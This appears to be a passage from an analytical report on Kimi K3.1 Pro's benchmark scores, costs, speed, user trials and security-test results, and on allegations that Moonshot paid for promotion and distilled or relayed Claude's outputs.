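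Terminal-Bench-Science is the best example. Its tasks are public, and Moonshot included it in its own launch comparison. Moonshot's scores for Kimi, Opus and Astra are all four or five points higher than Artificial Analysis's, but in both sets of results Kimi trails Opus by about 25 points and Astra by 29 or 30. Kimi's largest weakness in v5 was therefore already visible in Moonshot's results four days earlier, and Artificial Analysis only gave it more weight.

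Low scores on the private coding test aren't limited to open-weight models either. Gemini 4 Argon scored 25.7% on FrontierCode 2.0, almost the same as Kimi, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 beat both. If Kimi's low score were a sign of tuning, Gemini's would also be suspect.

Kimi may still have benefited from training on tasks like those in Terminal-Bench 4.0, the test where it does best relative to its rivals. But v5 kept that test at the same weight, so any such benefit is in both the 55 and the 46 and can't explain the drop.

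HLE-Diamond is harder to interpret. Opus scored seven percentage points higher on it than on the old exam, while Kimi scored 15 points lower. Kimi may be weak on the image questions, but that probably doesn't explain the whole drop. If it had still answered 52% of the text questions correctly, it would have scored 38% without getting a single image question right. It probably got some of those right, so it must have done worse on the text questions too.

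Kimi's score may also have fallen because the model had memorised answers to the old exam, whose questions and answers have long been on the internet. Some of those answers were wrong, and a model that had learned a wrong answer would gain a point on the old exam and lose it on the corrected one. The larger share of knowledge questions seems at least as likely an explanation, because extra reinforcement learning adds few facts. Kimi's score on the 728 text questions, split into reasoning and knowledge, would help to tell these explanations apart.

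If memorisation did play a part, it probably happened before the training that turned K3 into K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis measured K3 at 46.9% on the old exam and 26.9% on HLE-Diamond, a larger drop than K3.1 Pro's. K3.1 Pro therefore scored five points higher than K3 on the old exam and ten points higher on the new one. If the later training had been tuned to the old exam, the larger gain would have been on that exam.

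AA-Omniscience provides limited evidence on whether models in general had trained on its published questions. For v1.1, Artificial Analysis removed the 600 questions it had published, along with questions that had become too easy. Both changes should lower the scores of a model that had trained on the published questions, but the combined score fell by only two points on average, on a scale from −100 to 100.

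Tuning might explain some of the 2.2 points from HLE-Diamond and some of the 3.1 from FrontierCode. It is unlikely to explain most of either, and it is a poor explanation for Terminal-Bench-Science.

#### Harder tasks

A harder test can widen the gap between models even if none of them has been tuned to any benchmark. On CritPt, for example, if Kimi and Opus both solve all of the 30 removed problems, the 16-point gap on the hard subset would be only nine points on the full set of 70. Removing those problems would then account for 0.7 of the 1.6 index points that CritPt contributes to the gap.

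The best evidence for this effect comes from comparing one model at different effort settings, since its training and exposure to public tests stay the same. The gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5 at low effort and at max effort grew from 20 points on v4.3 to 29 on v5, and the gap for GPT-6.1 Sol doubled from 10 to 20. So v5 spreads scores out more in general, by a factor of about 1.5 to 2 in these two cases.

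Scaling Kimi's original three-point deficit by the same factor would give a gap of four to six points. The simplest explanation for the other six to eight points is that v5 gives more weight to things Kimi does badly.

#### Science and the loss of GDPval-AA

Research work is one of those things, although science's weight in the index only rose from 20% in v4.3.2 (SciCode and CritPt) to 25% in v5. The kind of work changed more. In SciCode, the model writes pieces of code that solve scientific problems, and Kimi scored 61%. In Terminal-Bench-Science, the agent has to carry out a whole analysis, and Kimi scored 34%.

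K3.1 Pro's score is still a large improvement over Kimi K3's 8.1%. It is also well ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, which scored 13%, and most other open-weight models that Artificial Analysis tested, which scored under 10%. K3.1 Pro is unusually good at this work for an open-weight model, but Opus and Astra are much better.

Removing GDPval-AA hurt Kimi's total but not its position relative to Opus. If the index scaled Elo as assumed earlier, Kimi got 6.7 of its 55 points from that test and Opus got 6.8 of its 58. Opus made up for the loss with points from the new tests, FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, which together contribute 15.8 points to its v5 score and 8.9 to Kimi's.

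The removal did help Astra, which had a lower GDPval-AA rating than Kimi. Every 100 Elo points between them were worth half an index point, so even a 200-point gap would account for only one point of the 13-point swing from Kimi leading Astra by two to trailing it by 11.

Which version is fairer depends on how someone plans to use the model. A company that mainly needs presentations and spreadsheets has reason to prefer the old version because it includes GDPval-AA, on which Kimi and Opus are practically tied. For a research laboratory, Terminal-Bench-Science is more relevant than either total.

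### Comparing models over time with the Progress Index

Artificial Analysis launched a second index together with v5. The Intelligence Index can't measure progress over several years because its tests keep changing, as Kimi K3's fall from 57 to 44 showed. Keeping the same tests for years wouldn't work either. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) calls it a mistake to measure all past models with a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. Old tests can't separate today's models, which all score close to the maximum, and older models would score close to zero on new tests.

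Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the Progress Index as an item response theory estimate of general capability across the company's evaluations. Item response theory comes from educational testing. It estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tasks together, from the pattern of successes and failures. In a common version,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

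where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. The formula has the same shape as the one for Elo ratings, with a task in place of the opponent. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance.

For example, if a is 1, two models with abilities of 3 and 4 have a 95% and 98% chance of success on a task with a difficulty of 0. On a task with a difficulty of 3.5, their chances are 38% and 62%. The difference in ability is the same, but the gap between their chances grows from three percentage points to 24. The method accounts for this when it estimates ability, whereas a weighted average like the Intelligence Index does not.

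A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no tests in common. But models from the years between have scores on both older and newer tests, and those scores show how much harder the newer tests are. According to 杨, the index covers the main language models since November 2022, and its design draws on a similar index from Epoch AI.

#### What the 93 days measure

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka used the Progress Index to measure how far open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had matched or exceeded its score. Claude Fable 5.1 was the first proprietary model to reach Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 337.

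By Raschka's count, this happened on September 1. Moonshot opened access to K3.1 Pro 52 days later, on October 23, and released the weights on November 4, 64 days after September 1. The widely repeated figure of 93 days is the time from September 1 to December 3, when Raschka wrote the article. The count grows daily until a better open-weight model comes out.

EconoTimes misread the 93-day figure as the time Kimi took to catch up, writing that it reached the American model's level "within 93 days". Catching up took 64 days, or 52 for people who don't need the weights. Both are shorter than the 71 days Raschka gives for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the 95 for Kimi K3 and the 130 for DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from January 2025 that drew worldwide attention.

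The lag is a rough measure, because the best proprietary score rises in steps. Kimi scores higher than any proprietary model available before September 1, but no higher than Fable 5.1. The lag would be 64 days whether Kimi's score was almost equal to Fable 5.1's or several points lower. Raschka also points out that developers may have had stronger models they hadn't released.

Models with similar overall scores can also differ widely on individual tests. Fable 5.1 beat Kimi by 60% to 37% on HLE-Diamond, but Kimi led by 67% to 52% on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

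### The standing in early December 2026

The release of Kimi's weights on November 4 changed the comparison between open-weight and proprietary models more than any test result did. It cut the best open-weight models' gap to Opus 5.5 on v5 from 26 points to 12, although Kimi's own score stayed the same. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi* still listed 46, now on v5.0.1, and labelled the model "Open".

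Kimi's rivals have improved since then. Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index on December 3 with 368 points, 31 more than Kimi. That is a large gap on this scale, because the best public score had risen by at most 45 points in almost six months, from at least 323 for Claude Fable 5 in June.

In early December, EconoTimes put Kimi 11 to 12 points behind the leading proprietary models on the Intelligence Index. Those figures match its October gaps to GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, so the estimate probably leaves out newer models such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Kimi probably trails the best of those by more. But on Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi's 67.2% still ranks ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon.

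Kimi remains the strongest open-weight model on the Progress Index. The strongest American one is Ergo, whose weights Amazon released on December 1. Ergo scored 323, 14 points below Kimi. Fable 5 had reached Ergo's level 175 days before Ergo's release.

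## What the scores cost in money, tokens and time

Moonshot charges half as much per token for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5. On v4.3.2 of the Intelligence Index, Kimi scored only three points below Opus at about a third of the cost per task, which made it good value. On v5, however, GPT-6.1 Sol scored nine points higher than Kimi at about a third of Kimi's cost.

### From token prices to cost per task

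Providers charge for the tokens a model reads (input) and the tokens it writes (output), including its reasoning. An agent sends the record of its work back to the model at every step, so most of its input is text that the provider has already processed. Providers keep the results of that processing in a cache and charge much less for reading them again.

| Price per million tokens | New input | Cached input | Output |
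|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2 | $0.20 | $10 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro Highspeed | $4 | $0.20 | $20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | $20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | – | $10 |

Kimi's prices come from Franzen and Sol's from Willison. The Opus prices come from *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026), which also lists a $5 charge per million tokens for writing new text to the cache.

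For each test in the index, Artificial Analysis adds up the cost of input, cache reads, cache writes, reasoning and answers, and divides the total by the number of tasks. It then averages the tests using their index weights, w:

cost per task = sum of w × (cost of the test / number of tasks)

The published cost per task depends heavily on how the tasks are weighted. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, running Opus 5.5 on the whole of v4.3.2 cost $8,708. That averages about $0.90 for each of the roughly 9,800 tasks, but the published cost per task is $5.98. More than 8,000 of the tasks are single questions from Humanity's Last Exam and AA-Omniscience, which are cheap to run and have only a quarter of the weight, so the published figure mostly reflects long agentic tasks.

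Artificial Analysis introduced cost per task in June and described it as a plain average over all tasks. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported $0.94 per task for Kimi K3 on v4.1. The same model cost $2.00 per task on v4.3.2 because the tests were longer and perhaps also because the formula had changed. Costs, like scores, are comparable only within one version of the index.

### Costs on v4.3.2

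| Model | Effort setting | Score | Cost per task | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | max | 58 | $5.98 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | – | 55 | $2.11 | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | max | 53 | $3.26 | 54 |
| GPT-6 Astra | extra high | 52 | $2.31 | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | high | 51 | $1.73 | 49 |
| GPT-6 Astra | medium | 50 | $1.54 | 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | low | 46 | $0.82 | 47 |
| Kimi K3 | max | 44 | $2.00 | 44 |
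| Kimi K3 | low | 30 | $1.15 | 48 |

The figures for Astra and Kimi K3 come from Artificial Analysis's comparison of the two models. No Astra setting beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on both score and cost. At max effort, Astra scored two points lower and cost about 50% more. At extra high, the setting closest to Kimi in cost, it scored three points lower.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored one point more than Kimi but probably cost much more to run. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 56 on the Intelligence Index* (2026) quotes Artificial Analysis as saying that Sonnet used more output tokens per task than any model tested before. Franzen describes Kimi's prices as similar to Sonnet's, so the extra tokens would have made Sonnet more expensive.

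### Why half the price doesn't mean half the cost

Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, and each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, of which the model writes 400. Over the session, the model writes 40,000 tokens and reads about 99,000 new tokens. It also rereads about 4.85 million tokens from the cache, because the record gets longer with every step.

| Part of the bill | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 |
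|---|---|---|
| Cached input | $0.97 | $0.97 |
| New input | $0.20 | $0.50 |
| Output | $0.40 | $0.80 |
| Total | $1.57 | $2.27 |

In this example, Kimi costs about 70% as much as Opus, even though its prices for new input and output are half as high, because the largest part of the bill is cached input, for which both companies charge the same. Without a cache discount, rereading the record would cost almost $10 with Kimi and twice that with Opus.

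The example assumes that both models need the same number of tokens, which they rarely do. On v4.3.2, Kimi wrote 150 million output tokens, well above the median of 87 million for comparable models, but Opus wrote 260 million. At list prices, this output cost $1,500 for Kimi and $5,200 for Opus, about 3.5 times as much. Kimi therefore cost less on the index because it used fewer tokens and because each token was cheaper.

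By contrast, Moonshot cut all three prices by a third from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro, but the cost per task rose from $2.00 to $2.11. At K3's prices, K3.1 Pro would have cost about $3.17 per task, so it must have used substantially more tokens than K3. Moonshot's extra training improved the scores partly by getting the model to do more work on each task.

### Costs on v5

| Model | Effort setting | Score | Cost per task |
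|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | max | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | max | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | max | 55 | $1.27 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | – | 46 | $3.68 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro Highspeed | – | 46 | $4.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | low | 35 | $0.98 |

The Kimi costs come from Artificial Analysis and are for v5.0.1, a minor revision. Kimi, Opus and Astra each cost 68% to 91% more than on v4.3.2, probably because v5 gives more weight to long agentic tasks.

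GPT-6.1 Sol clearly beats Kimi on both score and cost. Both have the same list prices for new input and output, so Sol's much lower cost must come mainly from using fewer tokens, unless OpenAI's cache prices are very different. GPT-6.1 Terra may beat Kimi too. Artificial Analysis puts Terra's cost at $0.96 per task, the lowest among the ten highest-scoring models in its comparison, and Terra scored 42% on FrontierCode 2.0 to Kimi's 25.5%. The most expensive of the ten was Claude Fable 5.1, at $13.04. Gemini 4 Argon placed sixth on v5, so its cost presumably lies between those two.

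Kimi Highspeed has the same prices as Opus 5.5 for new input, cached input and output. Opus still cost 2.3 times as much per task. Anthropic's charge for cache writes accounts for a little of the difference, but most of it must come from Opus using more tokens.

Whether Opus is worth the extra money depends on what a failure costs. If each index point meant one more success per hundred tasks, which is only a rough approximation, Opus would cost $636 more than standard Kimi per hundred tasks and produce 12 more successes, or $53 per additional success. That could be worth paying if a failed task wastes an hour of an engineer's time. Compared with Sol, each additional success from Opus would cost about $290.

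### What effort settings do to the ranking

At low effort, Opus 5.5 scores 11 points lower than Kimi and costs about a quarter as much. At max effort, it scores 12 points higher than Kimi and costs almost three times as much.

A fairer comparison would use settings that cost about the same. If Opus gained the same number of points each time its cost doubled, it would score about 48 at Kimi's cost of $3.68. Astra's five settings on v4.3.2 follow this pattern to within about a point. By this estimate, Kimi trails Opus by about two points at equal cost, instead of 12.

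At high effort, Astra would still be well ahead of Kimi. Astra's cost at max effort was 1.9 times as high on v5 as on v4.3.2, and the same increase would bring its cost at high effort to about $3.30. On v4.3.2, Astra scored two points less at high effort than at max. Even if that gap were twice as large on v5, Astra would score 53 at high effort, which is seven points more than Kimi, and would cost slightly less.

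Extra effort also adds fewer points per dollar towards the top of the scale. On v4.3.2, moving Astra from low to medium added four points for $0.72 per task, while moving it from extra high to max added one point for $0.95. A user with thousands of routine tasks might stop at medium.

However, higher effort is sometimes better value. Sol at max costs $0.29 more than Opus at low effort and scores 20 points higher. Sol scores only about 35 at low effort, so anyone who chose it for its v5 score and then ran it at low effort would get a weaker model than Kimi.

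Artificial Analysis publishes separate results for Kimi K3 at low and max effort but only one for standard K3.1 Pro, presumably at max. K3.1 Pro's low or medium setting might offer better value. Switching K3 from max to low on v4.3.2 cut the cost by 43% but lost 14 points, a worse trade than Astra's seven-point loss for a 75% saving.

### Speed and the Highspeed version

Kimi K3.1 Pro generates 77 output tokens per second, which is slightly slower than the average of 81 for comparable models but faster than Astra. It still takes 38.6 minutes per task on v5.0.1 because it writes so much. Claude Opus 5 takes 25.5 minutes at max effort, and the median for models in its price range is 12.8 minutes, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5*.

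These times cover only the model's own work. A coding agent may also have to wait for programs to compile and tests to finish, and a faster model doesn't shorten that wait.

Moonshot AI says the Highspeed version runs two to three times as fast as the standard one. Results from Artificial Analysis support this, as Highspeed took 16.3 minutes per task and the standard version took 38.6. The wait for the first token of an answer was also shorter, at 71 seconds instead of 154.

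Highspeed doubles the price of new input and output but raises the cost per task by only 20%, from $3.68 to $4.42. If both versions used the same tokens, cached input would have to account for 80% of the standard version's cost. That is possible in very long sessions, but Highspeed may have happened to use fewer tokens in its test run. A user pays $0.74 more to save 22 minutes, or about $2 per hour saved. That is cheap if a person is waiting for the result, but a waste of money for a job that runs overnight.

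### Running Kimi on one's own hardware

Someone who downloads Kimi's weights pays for computers, electricity and staff instead of tokens. 问舟 estimates that the weights need about 5.6 terabytes of storage in a common 16-bit format, or 1.4 terabytes if each parameter is compressed to four bits. That compression may make the model less accurate.

Whether running the model oneself saves money depends mostly on how busy the hardware is. Through Moonshot's interface, an agent that works continuously costs about $5.70 an hour, based on $3.68 for 38.6 minutes. If suitable servers cost $50 an hour, including electricity and maintenance, they would break even with nine agents running at all times, provided they could serve all nine as fast as Moonshot does. If the agents worked only eight hours a day, it would take about 26 of them, because the servers cost the same when idle.

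Most users will probably benefit indirectly, through competition between hosting companies. Until November 4, only Moonshot could set Kimi's price. Other companies can now offer the model, subject to its licence, and Moonshot AI's download page includes instructions for running it with vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. But a host would have to cut Kimi's cost per task on v5 by about two thirds to match Sol's, and Kimi would still score nine points lower.

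Kimi could be cheaper to run than Sol for an organisation that already owns suitable servers with spare capacity, because the main extra cost of each task is electricity.

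## Other evaluators, security tests and reports from users

Arena, a platform where people try AI models on their own tasks, offers a check on the scores from Artificial Analysis and Moonshot. In early November 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro at max effort placed 13th in its Agent Arena ranking and first among open-weight models, according to 凤凰网's *月之暗面开源Kimi K3.1 Pro，登顶Agent Arena开源模型榜* (2026). The 12 entries above it were therefore all proprietary, but 凤凰网 doesn't name them, so it is unclear where Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon placed. Arena includes the effort setting in each entry's name, so some of the 12 may be the same model at different settings.

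### What Arena's users found

Agent Arena evaluates agents on real jobs that people give them, rather than on fixed tasks with an answer key. It looks for signs of how each session went, such as whether the user complained or confirmed that the job was done, and reports them as percentages above or below average.

| Signal | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | K3.1 Pro's place among open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
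| Overall | +0.9% | +5.1% | 1st |
| Reliability of shell commands | −4.5% | +7.9% | 1st |
| Praise versus complaints | +1.3% | +7.7% | – |
| Changing course after feedback | – | +6.5% | 1st |
| Success confirmed by the user | +3.8% | +3.9% | 4th |

K3.1 Pro did no better than K3 on confirmed success, the measure here closest to passing a benchmark task. Users may have given the newer model harder jobs, or left without saying whether the work was finished, but the result is still surprising for a model that gained eleven points on v4.3.2 of the Intelligence Index. The large gain in shell commands is more consistent with the index result, since Kimi improved most on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

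The ranking draws on more than 17,500 sessions, but its precision depends on whether those are all Kimi's or cover every model. If 40 models shared them equally, each would have about 440. For a simple yes-or-no signal, the gap between two models would then have a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points. K3.1 Pro's overall gain of 4.2 points could easily be luck, but its 12-point gain in shell commands would be too large to explain that way.

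Arena also runs blind votes, in which people choose between answers without knowing which models wrote them. In the week before K3.1 Pro's launch, Gemini 4 Argon led the overall ranking with an Elo rating of 1525, Opus 5.5 had 1507 and Kimi K3 had 1488, according to *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (杨, 2026). With those ratings, voters should prefer Opus to K3 only 53% of the time, although K3 was 14 points behind Opus on v4.3.2. Voters can judge whether a single answer is clear and helpful, but not whether the model could finish a job that takes hours. A high place in these votes would therefore be weak evidence that K3.1 Pro matches Opus as an agent.

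### Finding and fixing security flaws

Artificial Analysis has a Cyber Index, which doesn't count towards its Intelligence Index. It measures how well an agent finds flaws in software and repairs them without breaking anything else. The agent works from the source code, and no task requires it to build a working attack.

Artificial Analysis (2026) combines three tests. CWE-Bench-AA has 120 private tasks in which the agent audits a real open-source project for a particular kind of flaw and fixes it. DeepsecBench-AA, also private, compares the flaws an agent finds with a list that experts have verified. CyberGym-E2E-AA requires the agent to find, reproduce and fix memory errors in 131 projects written in C or C++.

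| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Index | 41% | 64% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017: 57% |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA | 58% | 95% | Daybreak Blue: 93% |

These scores come from Franzen. Kimi leads Daybreak Blue by only two or three of the 131 tasks, so the two are practically tied. It leads K3 by about 48 tasks, far more than chance would explain.

If the three tests count equally, CyberGym accounts for 12 of the 23 points that Kimi gained on the Cyber Index, and K3.1 Pro's average on the two private tests would be about 48%, 16 points higher than K3's. Kimi is therefore much less dependable at security work in general than the 95% suggests. But it also improved on tasks that Moonshot couldn't have seen in advance, even though Moonshot reportedly removed cybersecurity data from one stage of training.

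K3.1 Pro's odds of success on CyberGym were about 14 times K3's, almost the same factor as on Terminal-Bench 4.0. This makes it more likely that K3's puzzling 13% on Terminal-Bench reflected a real weakness in this kind of work. A technical fault could still have lowered both of K3's scores, because Artificial Analysis ran both tests.

The scores don't show whether Kimi is better at security work than Opus 5.5, Astra or Argon, because Franzen's comparison includes none of them. Artificial Analysis calls the index a "like-for-like comparison", but models given the same tasks may not be equally free to attempt them. Its chart separates successes from "safety blocks", which are presumably attempts that a model or its provider refused to continue. If a model could solve 90% of the tasks but its safeguards blocked one in five, regardless of difficulty, it would succeed on only 72%. A company choosing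 a model for its security team would care about that lower figure, unless it could get the restrictions lifted, but comparing the models' underlying skill would require results without blocks.

### What people found when they tried it

Willison asked Kimi K3.1 Pro for an SVG drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle. SVG describes pictures in code, so the request is a quick check of spatial reasoning: the model has to work out where the wheels, frame, legs and pedals go without seeing the result. At max effort, it drew a good bicycle frame and put the pelican's feet on the pedals, but both legs were on the same side of the frame. Willison has used the same request on many models, so developers have had plenty of time to notice it.

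孙欣's *Kimi半年三次道歉* (2026), an article for the magazine China Entrepreneur, describes a longer trial. The independent developer 杳晦 asked Kimi to build a desktop program from scratch, with an interface that combined Rococo, Monet and Mucha. Over about six hours, the model completed ten tasks, including collecting the images and writing the code. It diagnosed three problems itself: incompatible software versions, a file in the wrong place and a failed download. The session used 14% of the developer's weekly allowance. The model's persistence fits its high score on Terminal-Bench, which rewards that quality.

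Visual work went less smoothly for 田渝 (2026), in *技术至上的kimi，遇到了全球化难题*, who gave Kimi five creative jobs through its desktop app.

| Job | Result | Share of monthly allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive 3D model of a mechanical keyboard | Main structure complete, with little rework | 1.46% |
| Website on the history of art | Thin at first; expanded to 30 artists and 30 works | 4.92% |
| Video of a pelican cycling by the sea | Good on the first attempt | 5.98% |
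| Courtyard in the style of Suzhou | Three versions; details still wrong | 6.21% |
| Scene from the classical tale *Peach Blossom Spring* | Three versions; lighting still unnatural | 6.91% |

Kimi struggled with the courtyard scene. Its first version looked like toy bricks. The second had a better viewpoint, but a fan floated in midair and some fruit was stuck in the roots of a tree. The stones in the third looked like foam, even though Kimi had a reference photo. Kimi nearly matched Opus on BenchCAD, but that test involves rebuilding a visible object, which is easier to check than creating a convincing scene from a short description.

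None of these people ran Opus, Astra or Argon on the same tasks. Their reports show what Kimi can do and how it fails, but not how it compares with the other three models.

#### Complaints about usage limits

Many subscribers complained that K3.1 Pro used up their allowance too quickly. One told 孙欣's magazine that one request to review a project's architecture started five sub-agents (extra copies of the model that work on parts of a job) and used up a five-hour allowance in under 20 minutes. On October 26, Moonshot apologised to subscribers for "unnecessary" use of their allowances, restored up to a quarter of their monthly quota and said it was reducing sub-agent calls and shortening outputs.

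Part of the increase came from the model itself. In one developer's comparison, K3.1 Pro used about 1.44 million tokens on a task, 2.4 times the 610,000 that K3 used. Even after Moonshot's price cut of a third, the task would cost almost 60% more. In other comparisons, K3.1 Pro used as little as 1.6 times as many tokens as K3, which is about what Artificial Analysis's costs imply.

In 田渝's pelican video, however, the model used only 0.13% of the monthly allowance, while a plugin used 5.85%. A subscriber who runs out of quota may therefore have used most of it on the app's tools rather than the model, and Artificial Analysis's cost per task doesn't cover those tools.

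### The allegation of paid praise

On October 24, the day after the launch, an X user named Elshayib alleged that Kimi was paying people outside China to promote the model and asking them not to label their posts as paid partnerships. According to 田渝, the alleged campaign required creators to submit their text for approval, and the instructions included a comparison with Opus 5.5. Nobody had verified the documents by late October, and it was unclear whether they came from Moonshot or an outside agency. 孙欣 reports that Moonshot had not responded by October 30.

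X then penalised several accounts that had posted about the model. It penalised two posts by one reviewer, Lumina, who denied receiving money or early access from Moonshot and said the posts came from testing the model on Arena before its release. Some people said they had to add a paid-partnership label before they could recover their accounts or appeal. The presence or absence of a label on a post about Kimi therefore doesn't prove whether its author was paid.

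If the allegation is true, enthusiastic posts from the launch are poor evidence, especially those that compare Kimi with Opus without showing the work. The allegation would not change the benchmark scores. For example, praise on X doesn't affect a program that checks whether an agent repaired a file. Arena's votes also have some protection, because voters don't see the models' names.

### The allegations of training on Claude

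Anthropic and the US government have accused Moonshot of distillation without permission. Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs. It is a common technique, and Anthropic uses it to improve its own models.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot and two other Chinese companies of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil Claude, CyberScoop reported. In July, the US official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had targeted Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers objected that there was no evidence for the claim, and some pointed to Kimi K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

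In September, Anthropic gave more detail in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It counted more than 23 million distillation exchanges by Moonshot between May and July, according to 金融界's *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026). It also alleged that Moonshot had passed some customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. According to 林's summary of Anthropic's account in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (2026), Moonshot relayed nearly 300,000 requests over ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, mostly to Opus models, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

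Anthropic is well placed to detect such activity because it can see its own account records, but it is also one of Moonshot's main competitors. Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg. It publicly denied the allegation the day after the report and said it would take legal action, according to 孙欣.

#### What distillation would change

If Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's answers, Kimi would still have solved the same tasks, and users would get the same work from it. The allegation matters more for explaining the scores, because Anthropic would deserve some of the credit for Kimi's progress, and Moonshot might find it harder to keep up if it lost access to Claude.

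Copying alone probably can't explain Kimi's best result. The alleged exchanges ended in July, before Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Claude Fable 5.1, which came out in September, scored 15 percentage points lower than Kimi on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Training on only a teacher model's successful attempts may help the new model outperform its teacher, but a gap that large suggests Moonshot's own reinforcement learning contributed a lot.

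Distillation could inflate Kimi's scores in two ways. If the exchanges included questions from public tests, Kimi could have learned Claude's answers to them, which would add to the existing doubts about tuning. Kimi might also have picked up Claude's style, in which case any bias the Claude judge in GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase has towards Claude models might also help Kimi. K3.1 Pro's results show no direct evidence of either effect.

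#### What relaying would change

Relaying is a more serious problem for a benchmark, because if Moonshot had passed test questions to Claude, the scores would partly measure Claude. Anthropic's allegation predates K3.1 Pro and concerns customers' requests, not tests. However, both of Kimi's index scores come from the period when only Moonshot could run the model.

The scores make widespread relaying to Opus 5.5 unlikely. Kimi did far worse than Opus 5.5 on HLE-Diamond but better on Terminal-Bench 4.0, whereas a service that sent most of its work to Opus should have had similar strengths and weaknesses. Relaying to an older Claude model, or only for some tasks, would be harder to detect.

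Because the weights are published, an evaluator can check this by running K3.1 Pro on its own servers, where Moonshot can't redirect requests, and repeating a few of the tests. Terminal-Bench 4.0 would be a good choice because its tasks are public and it contributed so much to Kimi's gain on v4.3.2. A score near 67% would rule out relaying as the explanation for that gain. A much lower score would need more investigation, since a different set-up can also lower the score.
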